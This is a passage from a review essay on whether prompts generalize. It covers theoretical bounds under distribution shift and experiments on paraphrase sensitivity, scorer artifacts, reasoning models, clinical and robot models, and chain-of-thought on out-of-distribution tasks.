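The guarantee can be informative when the list of candidates is short. Li and Long compared 64 ways of choosing examples for a prompt that classifies bank customers' questions. Their bounds held in all 24,000 simulated selections. In over 99% of trials, one of their selection rules could guarantee a lower error than a prompt without examples, given 64 reused questions for Qwen2.5-7B or 128 for GPT-4.1-mini. This guarantee applies only to more questions of the same kind.

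In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that a prompt generalizes grows in proportion to the prompt's length. They describe this as the first result on generalization for prompting, but Akinwande and colleagues had already published a bound that depends on length. The matching lower bound is newer. Its proof constructs a special model in which each possible sample has its own prompt that makes the model answer that sample correctly and almost everything else wrongly. This shows that no better guarantee can hold for every model, but not that real models behave this way. The upper bound is also looser than the simple one. For a 100-token prompt and 1,000 items, it allows a gap of about 3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

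### Why a new wording can change the answer

In all these bounds, a reworded prompt counts as a different prompt with its own measured error, so the bounds don't imply that two prompts with the same meaning will score alike. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use a different kind of mathematics to explain why such prompts may score differently.

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Liu and Chu treat the logarithm of the next token's probability as a function of the hidden state at a given layer. They then apply a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the hidden states for two wordings, and *g* is the slope (gradient) at *h*₀, then

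ln π(*h*₁) − ln π(*h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

where π is the probability of the token. The size of the right-hand side is at most the length of *g* times the distance between the two hidden states. The account therefore predicts that wordings whose hidden states lie further apart leave more room for different answers.

Liu and Chu checked this on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between two wordings grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope shrank, but not enough to stop the product of slope and distance from rising. Within each model family, when the product was higher, the set of questions the model got right varied more between templates.

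Liu and Chu also overwrote one wording's hidden state with the other's partway through the computation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed by 2.49 on average between wordings, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting at a quarter of the model's depth reduced the difference to 1.66, and at three quarters to 0.73. They take this as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity. But the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing part of one computation with part of another makes the outputs more alike almost by construction.

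A more basic problem is that a first-order expansion is reliable only for small distances, and the distances here become large. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and that they looked at only one token. The difference can also be small even when its upper limit is high. The account is of limited help in predicting which edits are risky. Typos usually moved the hidden state further than paraphrases did, but the paper contradicts itself on whether replacing words with synonyms or rearranging tokens moves it further. All 11 models are small and none is a reasoning model, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the systems people now use.

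### The extra term when the data change

To extend the first bound to new data, let *d* be the total variation distance between the source distribution, where the designer measured the error, and the target distribution, where the prompt will be used. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. "The prompt gets this item wrong" is one such event, so its probability can differ by at most *d*. The bound becomes

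*R*(target) ≤ *r*(source) + √[ (ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*) ] + *d*

More source items shrink the square root but do not change *d*. If the source is tweets and the target is product reviews, and no text could occur in both, *d* equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A simple sentiment prompt might still do very well on the reviews, but it can also fail. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimized prompts that may hold up on held-out source data yet degrade on shifted tasks. The formula does not include the distance from the model's training data, which some researchers think determines whether chain-of-thought prompting helps.

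Estimating *d* is usually impractical. It depends on the correct answers as well as the inputs, so the designer would need labelled items from the target, and could use those to test the prompt directly. Even for the inputs alone, two samples of free text have almost no items in common, so comparing them item by item can't distinguish a small shift from a large one.

Further assumptions can make the problem manageable. The most common is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their correct answers don't. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) gives guarantees for a chosen prompt in this case. It weights each source item by how much more likely that item is in the target. According to *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), a classifier can estimate such weights from unlabelled target data. But if a kind of request makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target, each example of it gets a weight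 of 100, and a source sample of 1,000 will contain about one such example. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger samples, and that cutting them off generally biases the estimate. The assumption can also be false, as it was for the software and mascara reviews.

A different approach is to assume that similar inputs carry similar risks. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) studies systems that use past inputs to set a limit on a risk score, such as the model's chance of being wrong. Its bound on the chance of exceeding the limit has an extra term like *d*, which Opoku and Banahene relate to a measurable distance between the texts of old and new inputs. The constant relating the two is unknown, so they say the result is not a computable certificate.

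They also describe a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the inputs change. If the system learns the true risk after each decision, it can keep adjusting the limit so that the long-run share of violations stays near a target. In their MMLU experiment, the guaranteed margin was 2 points. This does not guarantee that the prompt works, because if it starts to fail on new inputs, the limit rises until violations are rare again.

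Without further assumptions, theory therefore supports confidence in a fixed prompt only on data from the same source as the labelled items. If a team labels about 600 randomly chosen items from a new source and tests the finished prompt on them, the first bound applies to that source with an allowed gap of 5 points, and *d* is no longer needed.

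## Experiments that reword the prompt

These bounds don't show whether two wordings of the same request will score alike, so researchers have to test them. They have done so since at least 2023, with seemingly contradictory conclusions. Some report that swapping a word for a synonym can ruin a prompt, while others report that wording barely affects modern models. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they reworded (the instruction or the question), how they scored the answers, and whether they looked at average scores or individual questions.

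### Early findings, 2023 and 2024

The early work is mostly of historical interest now, since its models are several generations old. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that changing a prompt's layout affects models' responses even when the change doesn't alter what the prompt asks. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased task instructions and found that both the scores and the ranking of models changed with the paraphrase. Cao and colleagues paraphrased individual users' queries that same year and reported the worst, best and average results across wordings. The worst case matters to a user who writes one version and doesn't know that another would have worked.

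In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) deliberately searched for wordings that lower performance. They took prompts that performed well and used search algorithms to introduce typos or replace words with similar ones. They also appended irrelevant text, such as "and true is true" repeated five times, and tried instructions translated into English from six other languages. This gave 4,788 altered prompts across eight tasks. They measured the relative fall in the score, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

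Replacing words did the most harm, lowering performance by 33% on average, while typos lowered it by about 20%. Performance fell by 21% for prompts with a few solved examples and by about 33% for prompts without them. The average fall was 69% for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure understates how much rewording can harm the model, because searching for the most damaging changes to its prompts was too expensive. Zhu and colleagues instead gave it prompts designed to break ChatGPT, and in their other tests such prompts usually did little harm to a model they weren't designed for.

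A deliberate search finds something close to the worst case. It shows how bad an unlucky wording can be, but not how often users will write one. At least 85% of participants in a study found the altered prompts acceptable, so users could plausibly write them, but that doesn't make them typical.

### Does the variation come from the model or the scorer?

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had blamed models for scoring errors. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, writing 12 prompt templates for each benchmark without changing the questions. Where they could, they scored the results both by the benchmark's usual rule and with a language-model judge (Gemini 2.0 Flash), which compared each response with the correct answer.

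On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual scoring rule compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options and ignores what the model writes. Under this rule, the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing among four options would give 25%, but Gemma-2 averaged 90% with the judge, so it was clearly not guessing. Some of the templates probably caused the scoring rule to fail. One asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and several labelled the options with numbers instead of letters.

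The ranking of models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates, where 1 means every template gives the same ranking. The table shows this average for the same four open models under both scorers. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark. OpenbookQA is another set of science questions, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

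| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual rule | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The judge helped on all three, but the paper's headline result comes from the most favourable row. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 on GPQA means the order still changed a lot. Including the three closed models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because strong and weak models are too far apart to swap places easily.

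A good scoring rule can do as well as a judge. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either scorer. Hua and colleagues also found that switching to the judge reduced the standard deviation of an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14 points to under 2, so better models can't explain the improvement.

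The case against crude scorers is strong, but the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's effect on the multiple-choice questions, because the switch also changed what was scored, from the model's probabilities to its written answer. A short program that read the written answer might have done just as well. The judge, Gemini, was also one of the seven models tested. Replacing it with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge made almost no difference, except that Gemini's own standard deviation fell from 2 points to 0.5.

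The human check supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hua and colleagues draw, which is that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Three students who didn't know the purpose of the study marked answers from one model per benchmark, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 templates gave the same result. For the other 27%, the answer was right under some of these ordinary templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA the figure was 48%. A rigid scoring rule can't be the reason, since people did the scoring. The MATH templates also came with different solved examples, so the 32% of questions with mixed results on that benchmark reflects more than wording.

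### Measuring each question across its wordings

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on such unstable questions. Faghih and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and reworded the question itself, whereas Hua and colleagues had reworded the instruction around it. For example, "What is the capital of France?" might become "Which city is France's capital?" GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidates, and other models filtered out any that changed the meaning. People who read 1,072 of the resulting pairs agreed with the filter on 97 to 98% of them. Each question had at least five wordings, and the study tested 18 to 21 models on each benchmark, all in their ordinary, non-reasoning mode.

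A question's accessibility, *A*, is the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. If a model gets a question right under six wordings out of ten, *A* is 0.6. A question with *A* strictly between 0 and 1 is wording-dependent, because the model answers it correctly under some wordings but not others. The table gives the median over models, in per cent. Each column has its own median, so the columns don't add up exactly.

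| Benchmark | How answers were scored | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Wording-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | several judges | 49 | 19 | 77 | 55 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | answer extraction | 71 | 46 | 87 | 37 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | symbolic check | 84 | 69 | 93 | 24 |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | structured check | 74 | 58 | 84 | 24 |
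| GSM8K (school maths) | symbolic check | 94 | 78 | 98 | 20 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | several judges | 3 | 0.5 | 7 | 6 |

The median score on MMLU is 71%, but only about 46% of questions are answered correctly in every wording. The original wording isn't systematically easier or harder than the others, but its results on individual questions can still be misleading. For the median model on TruthfulQA, the original wording gives the opposite result to most of the other wordings on 15% of questions.

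The figure for SimpleQA is low because, on most of its questions, every model failed under every wording, which counts as consistency. Hua and colleagues had reported low sensitivity to templates on SimpleQA as a sign that models are stable, and in their human check 88% of its questions had the same result under all 12 templates. That check used GPT-4.1-mini, which Faghih and colleagues also tested, so much of this agreement probably came from questions the model got wrong every time.

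### Rewording compared with asking again

A model can give different answers to exactly the same prompt, so some of this variation might have nothing to do with wording. To find out, Faghih and colleagues ran four models on questions from three benchmarks, with seven wordings per question and five randomly sampled answers per wording. They compared how often two answers differed in correctness with the same wording and with different wordings.

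In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the prompts were worded differently than when the wording was the same. For the open model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, for example, the rate was 17.2% with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got about 1% of questions right, so its correctness had little room to vary.

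Running one prompt several times is a common way to test reliability, but it measures only the randomness in generating an answer, which may be a smaller source of variation than differences in wording. A company might ask its support assistant the same question five times and get the same correct answer each time, but customers who phrase the question in their own way might still get wrong answers.

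### One success or five

Faghih and colleagues use accessibility to define two scores for a model that faces *k* randomly chosen wordings of the same question. The probability that all *k* fail is (1 − *A*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is 1 minus that. The probability that all *k* succeed is *A*^*k*. Averaging over the questions, written E, gives

Access@*k* = E[1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*]

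Reliable@*k* = E[*A*^*k*]

Access@*k* suits a tool whose mistakes are easy to catch. For instance, a program that can run tests on generated code can rephrase the request until the code passes. Reliable@*k* suits a system whose answers nobody checks.

Two invented models show how far apart these scores can be. One has *A* = 0.6 on every question. The other has *A* = 1 on 60% of the questions and 0 on the rest. Both answer 60% of randomly worded questions correctly. With *k* = 5, however, the scores are:

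| Model | Average accuracy | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 0.6 on every question | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99 | 0.6⁵ = 0.08 |
| *A* = 1 on 60% of questions, 0 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Five attempts don't let the uneven model solve any problem that it couldn't solve with one, but users can rely on it for the problems it can solve. The even model can solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, but it solves almost none of them reliably.

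### Stable averages and unstable answers

The uniform model in this example also shows how Hua and colleagues can find steady scores even though Faghih and colleagues find that individual answers change. Suppose we run it five times on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, rewording every question each time, and that the effect of rewording one question is independent of the effect of rewording another. About 91% of the questions will get a mixture of right and wrong answers. Yet the questions it newly gets wrong in each run will be roughly balanced by those it newly gets right, so the total score will have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points, and nearly every run will score between 57% and 63%.

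Gemma-2's score on ARC-Challenge varied by half a point between templates, but for 14% of the questions that people marked, the result changed under at least one template.

The independence assumption is reasonable when every question gets its own rewording. It is riskier when all the questions share a template, because a template that confuses the model could lower its results on all of them at once. Hua and colleagues found little of this effect when a judge scored the answers. They used only 12 templates per benchmark, but they report similar results on ARC-Challenge with over 100.

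Rankings based on averages are stable for the same reason. Faghih and colleagues ranked models by accuracy on the original wording and again by average accuracy over all wordings. Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order each pair of items, was between 0.90 and 0.99 depending on the benchmark. At 0.90, about 95% of pairs are in the same order. So one wording is probably enough to tell which of 20 models is generally better at maths.

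However, Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy over all wordings differed by at most 2 points, and in 53% of these pairs, one model led on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. This is partly a result of how the scores are defined. For any *A*, 1 − (1 − *A*)² + *A*² equals 2*A*, so Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average. If two models have equal averages, the one that leads on one of these scores must trail by the same amount on the other. The link is looser at *k* = 5, but it still makes opposite orders likely.

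The size of the gaps is better evidence. In 11 of the 118 pairs, both gaps were larger than 2 points. The biggest gaps were between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but the older model was 10 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9 points behind on Access@5. A developer who switched from the older model to the newer one would see almost no change in the average score but might get noticeably more complaints.

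### How much the scorer still contributes

If crude scorers caused so much of the variation in earlier studies, they might also be inflating the figures for wording-dependent questions, but some evidence suggests they aren't the whole explanation. TruthfulQA has the highest share of such questions, even though judges scored it. Faghih and colleagues also dropped any wording for which the judges disagreed or some model's answer couldn't be scored, which removed many of the cases where scoring errors are most likely.

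But the benchmarks in their table differ in subject as well as in scorer, so comparing rows can't separate the effects of the two. MMLU, at 37%, was scored by extracting the chosen option from the response, the kind of method that failed in Verma's experiments on GSM8K. Judges can also be inconsistent, particularly about answers that are partly right, and answers to TruthfulQA questions can easily be partly right. Other researchers could test the scorer's effect directly by scoring the same answers with a second method, as Hua and colleagues did for their own data, because Faghih and colleagues have published their models' answers and the judges' grades.

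Apart from scorer errors, some rewordings may have changed a question's meaning. Readers disagreed with the filter on about 2% of the reworded questions. TruthfulQA questions have a median of nine wordings, so if these disagreements are spread evenly, about 15% of the questions include a wording that a human reader wouldn't accept as equivalent. That is well below the 55% wording-dependent share on TruthfulQA, and a changed meaning won't always change the answer. On GSM8K, where the wording-dependent share is only 20%, the same problem could account for a larger part of the result.

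The software that runs the model adds some noise too. Faghih and colleagues ran four models twice on GSM8K with identical prompts and no deliberate randomness. Only 1.2 to 2.3% of the individual results changed, but because each question has several wordings, the estimate of *A* changed for 5.5 to 11.6% of the questions. While noise can make the published percentages too high, testing few wordings can make them too low, because adding wordings can only increase the share of questions with mixed results. The percentages are therefore rough estimates. They are too large to be only noise, but the difference between 20% and 24% is too small to rely on.

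### Whether a method's gain survives rewording

A developer choosing a prompting method cares more about whether it still beats the baseline after rewording than about whether scores vary. Most wording experiments compare models, so they don't answer this question, but Faghih and colleagues tested two kinds of method on reworded questions.

Asking 21 models to reason in steps on TruthfulQA raised accuracy by 0.7 points with the original wording and by 0.3 points on average over all wordings. These small gains fit the finding by Sprague and colleagues that the method helps mostly in maths and logic. But accessibility rose for 21% of questions and fell for 20%, so a user who switched to the method would see many answers change with little overall improvement.

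They also applied two prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, to five models each. The changes in accuracy were similar whether or not the questions were reworded:

| Benchmark | Change in the original wording | Average change over all wordings | Change in the share right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +7.7 | +8.4 | +9.1 |
| GSM8K | −2.6 | −1.8 | −3.0 |

On TruthfulQA, the optimizers' improvement doesn't depend on how the benchmark's questions are phrased. On GSM8K, the optimizers made results slightly worse under either test. The experiment left the optimized instructions unchanged in both cases, so it doesn't show what would happen if a colleague tidied one up, which is the change that made the invented method in the opening example lose its lead.

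### Reasoning models

How a prompt is written seems to have less effect on models that reason before answering, at least when they are good at the task. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. One prompt just asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert LSAT instructor and prescribed a method for working through the options, and the last told it to reply with only a single letter.

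No model showed a significant difference between the three prompts. A small test can miss a real difference, so Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of these tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed eight. These prompts differ far more than paraphrases do, so the result is also evidence about prompting methods. An expert persona and a prescribed chain of reasoning did not help models that already reason, and asking for a single letter did no harm, presumably because the models could still think before writing it.

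However, most of these models scored between 97% and 99%, which left little room for a prompt to improve them. None of the three prompts made them worse, but all three were sensible. The two weakest models, small ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, scored around 60%. They also showed no significant difference, but they passed none of the equivalence tests, so a modest effect is still possible.

The average scores of these two small models also hide changes in individual answers. Shuffling the answer options changed whether the models were right on 25 to 30% of the questions, but their overall scores moved by less than a point. The smaller model got 150 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 158 right that it had previously missed. Ku attributes this to randomness in the answers rather than the order of the options. Another of his experiments supports this explanation,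 because the models chose the same answer in all five runs of the same prompt on only 35 to 45% of the questions. Randomness between runs may therefore explain most of the variation here, unlike in most of Faghih and colleagues' comparisons.

Ku's results also show that small tests can mislead. On a recent exam with only 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53% with the plain prompt and 70% with the single-letter prompt. This difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set of 1,037 questions.

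Built-in reasoning doesn't make every model more consistent across wordings, though. When Faghih and colleagues switched it on in six sizes of Qwen3, the share of GSM8K questions that the models answered correctly in every wording rose from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 points and the share answered correctly in every wording by 11 points. The cause is unclear. It could be a scoring problem, since MMLU is the benchmark on which a program had to extract the answer, but the models also answered slightly more questions correctly in at least one wording with reasoning on.

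### Clinical images

Strong and weak models differed widely in a study of chest X-rays. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models that can read both images and text to say whether an X-ray was abnormal, given the image and a written report. They phrased the task as a plain question, a role-play, a formal request for a consultation and a checklist. They measured agreement among the four sets of answers using a kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

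When the prompt also included irrelevant reports from the patient's past, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had kappas of about 0.95. Three open models, Llama 3.2, LLaVA 1.5 and Janus-Pro, had kappas between 0.23 and 0.28. With those three, using a checklist instead of a plain question could easily change the answer a doctor sees. All the models had to answer yes or no, so rigid matching of free text is unlikely to explain the low kappas.

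Frontier models aren't always more robust than open ones. In another part of the study, Restrepo and colleagues made the image and the report conflict or left one of them out. The open Qwen2-VL was the most consistent model there, at 0.80, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.75. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because a model can be wrong in the same way under all four wordings.

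### Gene lists

A small experiment on genetic data gives the clearest example of answers that stay stable when a prompt is repeated but change when it is reworded. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene activity statistics and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, phrasing the request in two ways and running each configuration ten times. Repeating a prompt produced almost identical lists.

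Changing the phrasing had very different effects on the three models. Riasat measured the overlap between the two lists by dividing the number of genes on both by the number on either. The overlap was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. For lists of 20 genes, these values correspond to 17, 3 and 20 shared genes.

Riasat concedes that the two wordings differ in emphasis. One stresses statistical significance (how sure we are that a gene's activity changed) and the other stresses effect size (how much it changed). A careful human analyst might also produce two different lists, and Gemini may have followed a real difference in the instructions that Claude ignored. Claude's perfect consistency is only weakly reassuring, because in a related task it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

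This problem affects the whole field to some extent, because experimenters decide which wordings count as equivalent, and a perceptive person or a capable model can often detect a difference between them. The results are most convincing when independent people check the wordings, as they did for a sample of Faghih and colleagues' questions.

### Embedding models

An embedding model turns a text into a vector so that software can compare texts, for example to find the documents that best match a search. Some of these models accept a short instruction describing the purpose of the comparison. They don't write answers, so if their scores vary when the instruction is reworded, the variation can't come from a scorer misreading free text.

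In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six such models on 11 datasets with about 40 instructions for each. To make tasks comparable, they divided the standard deviation of the scores by their mean. The median of this ratio for a model was between 2% and 6%, but on individual tasks this ratio reached 30% to 45% for models in the BGE family. All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

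The leaderboard Kostiuk and Enevoldsen examined lets developers choose the instruction for their own model, so they may be tempted to pick whichever scores best. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model its best instruction on each task and left the others with their defaults, the largest BGE model rose from fifth place to third. When they also gave the others their worst instructions, any of the six models could come first. The second case is extreme, since developers don't control their competitors' prompts on a public leaderboard. But researchers who propose a new prompting method do control the baseline's prompt, and a poor choice would have the same effect whether it was careless or dishonest.

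They also found that most of the models' published scores were above the median score across plausible instructions. This can happen without cheating if the published score is the best from several instructions.

### Robot instructions

Rewording changes success rates most in robots that take instructions in words. These robots use vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and an instruction and output movements. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested two such models, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of its attempts when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". A harder gap to explain is that it succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". The simulator checks whether the robot has completed the task, so no one has to interpret a written answer.

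Watts and Cui searched for such pairs, so these are extreme cases. They tested 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of tests, and they estimate that about 21 would look significant by chance. That is a good reason to distrust the smaller differences, but with 50 attempts per phrase, chance can't explain the difference between success rates of 2% and 100%.

Large swings were much more common on tasks that had been part of π0.5's fine-tuning, where 44% of the pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks. Convoluted phrasing cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks but made no measurable difference on the others, where success was around 50%. Watts and Cui suggest that the model memorised particular phrases during fine-tuning and responds to language only where it was trained to.

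Robustness to rewording can be a sign that a model is ignoring its instructions. Watts and Cui cite LIBERO-PRO, a robot benchmark on which paraphrasing the instructions did not lower success rates, but neither did replacing them with nonsense, because the model repeated a memorised movement whatever it was told. An evaluator who tested only paraphrases would have judged that model robust. Adding a few instructions that ask for something different would expose the problem, since a good model should then change what it does.

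Fine-tuning on varied phrasings doesn't fully solve the problem. π0 had received such training, but its success rate at moving an aubergine still fell from 69% to 8% when the instruction left out the word "purple". Watts and Cui instead had a language model analyze which phrasings worked and write 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping the word "plate" and avoiding "dish". Another model then used the rules to rewrite each instruction before π0 received it. On 12 tasks that weren't used to develop the rules, rewriting raised success rates by 16 to 27% in relative terms, except when the instructions were already in the benchmark's standard form. Some effects of wording were too specific for any general rule, though. Adding "purple" raised success by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

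## Experiments that change the inputs

The experiments on wording changed how the prompt was phrased but kept the task the same. A developer also needs to know whether a prompting method still helps when the inputs change, for example when a prompt written for short maths problems is used on long ones, or when a classifier for tweets is used on product reviews.

### Accuracy can fall while the advantage grows

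Suppose a chain-of-thought prompt scores 80% on the original questions and 50% on new ones. It is tempting to conclude that the method doesn't generalize. But if a plain prompt fell from 70% to 30% on the same questions, the method's gain doubled from 10 points to 20. In general,

change in gain = fall in the baseline's accuracy − fall in the method's accuracy

which here is 40 − 30 = 10 points. The fall in accuracy tells a developer how many wrong answers to expect on the new questions. It is poor evidence about the prompting method, because the new questions may be harder under any prompt. Only the change in gain measures whether the method's benefit carries over, and many studies can't report it because they never ran the plain prompt.

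Researchers change the questions in three main ways:

- They alter known questions, for instance by changing the names or numbers in a maths problem and leaving its structure alone. If the new version is no harder, a lower score suggests that the original score depended on details of those particular questions, perhaps because the model had seen them in training.
- They make the same task longer or harder. The rules stay the same, so this tests whether the model can keep applying them. Accuracy will almost always fall, which makes the comparison with a plain prompt essential.
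- They take questions from another source or field. This comes closest to real use, but topic, style, difficulty and labelling conventions can all change at once, so a bad result is hard to explain.

### The "Mirage" study

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that chain-of-thought reasoning works on inputs like those in the training data but fails when inputs differ even moderately from them. They trained their own models from scratch on an artificial task so that they could control the training data.

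Each question in this task consists of a few letters and one or more operations. The operation F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. If the question is APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate result NCCY, note that F2 remains, and answer CCYN. The table shows how often the whole response was correct, including the intermediate step.

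| What was new in the test | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | same operations, same length | 100% |
| The combination of operations | trained on F1-F1, F1-F2 and F2-F1, tested on F2-F2 | 0.01% |
| One of the two operations | trained on F1-F1, tested on F1-F2 | 0% |
| Both operations | trained on F1-F1, tested on F2-F2 | 0% |
| The letters | trained on A to M, tested on N to Z | 0% |
| The number of letters | trained on 4, tested on 2, 3, 5 or 6 | 0% |

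The individual failures are more informative than the zero scores. In one model's training, F1 was always followed by F2. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, the model correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then wrote that F2 remained, applied it correctly and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. A model trained on four-letter questions gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter one. When models trained on F1-F2 were tested on F2-F1, every answer was right and every intermediate step was wrong, because the models still used the order from training and the two operations give the same result in either order.

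Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models copy patterns from training instead of working out what the question means. That is a fair description of these models, but the training data required little else. In the second row of the table, F1 is the only operation that ever follows an initial F2 during training. A model could therefore get every training question right by learning "after F2, do F1" and ignoring the second instruction. Zhao and colleagues later added a third operation, which reverses the letters, and accuracy on new combinations stayed below 10%. However, those training sets had the same gap, since only one operation ever followed the one that the test repeated. They also found that the models quickly learned an unfamiliar combination once it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. They call this a patch and not true generalization, but one would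 also expect this result if a few examples were enough to rule out the shortcut.

The tests of format are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of them. Changes to the letters and operations caused most of the drop, but those tokens define the question. In one published failure, deleting an operation turned a two-step question into a one-step question, and the model had seen only two-step questions in training. This is quite different from rephrasing a request without changing its meaning.

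Zhao and colleagues also give a bound on test error, with a term like the *d* in the earlier bound for shifted data. As before, a large distance doesn't imply a high error. The bound also omits the penalty for fitting the model to the same sample.

Zhao and colleagues report no baseline models trained on the same questions to give the answer directly, which is the study's biggest limitation for judging whether chain-of-thought has an advantage. If such models would also have scored zero on the new combinations, then writing out the steps did not lower accuracy. The experiment shows a severe fall in accuracy, but not whether chain-of-thought lost an advantage or ever had one.

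### Experiments with a direct-answer baseline

Two similar experiments did include that baseline. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on facts about 1,000 invented entities, which we can think of as people. The training data included every individual fact, such as each person's height, but had multi-step questions about only 90% of the people. They tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other 10%. One version of the model learned to write out the relevant facts before answering, and another learned to answer directly.

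Both versions scored 100% on questions about the familiar people, so the gain from writing steps was zero. On the others, the gain depended heavily on the task:

| Task, on people new to multi-step questions | With steps | Direct answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the tallest or shortest of three people | 96% | 91% | +5 |
| Sort three people by height (partial credit) | 92% | 18% | +74 |
| Follow two links, such as a person's employer and its city | 100% | 0% | +100 |
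| Find the one person who meets two conditions | 1% | 0% | +1 |

Chain-of-thought made nearly all the difference on unfamiliar material for two of the four tasks, but a test on familiar material would have suggested it was useless. People usually worry about the opposite error, that benchmarks make a method look better than it is. The benefit isn't automatic, though. On the task in the last row, the model got the intermediate steps right 93% of the time and still gave the wrong answer in almost every case. Architecture also matters. Pengmei and colleagues trained a Mamba model, a different kind of network, with a similar number of parameters, and it failed to generalize on the first task even with the steps.

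Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, made the problems longer instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to apply a list of operations to a string of symbols. The five operations included reversing the string and removing duplicates. Some versions of the model learned to write every step, restating the remaining operations and the current string each time, and others learned to give only the final string. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs.

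| Steps in training | Steps in test | With steps | Direct answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 91.8% | 10.9% | +80.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 22.3% | 0.7% | +21.6 |
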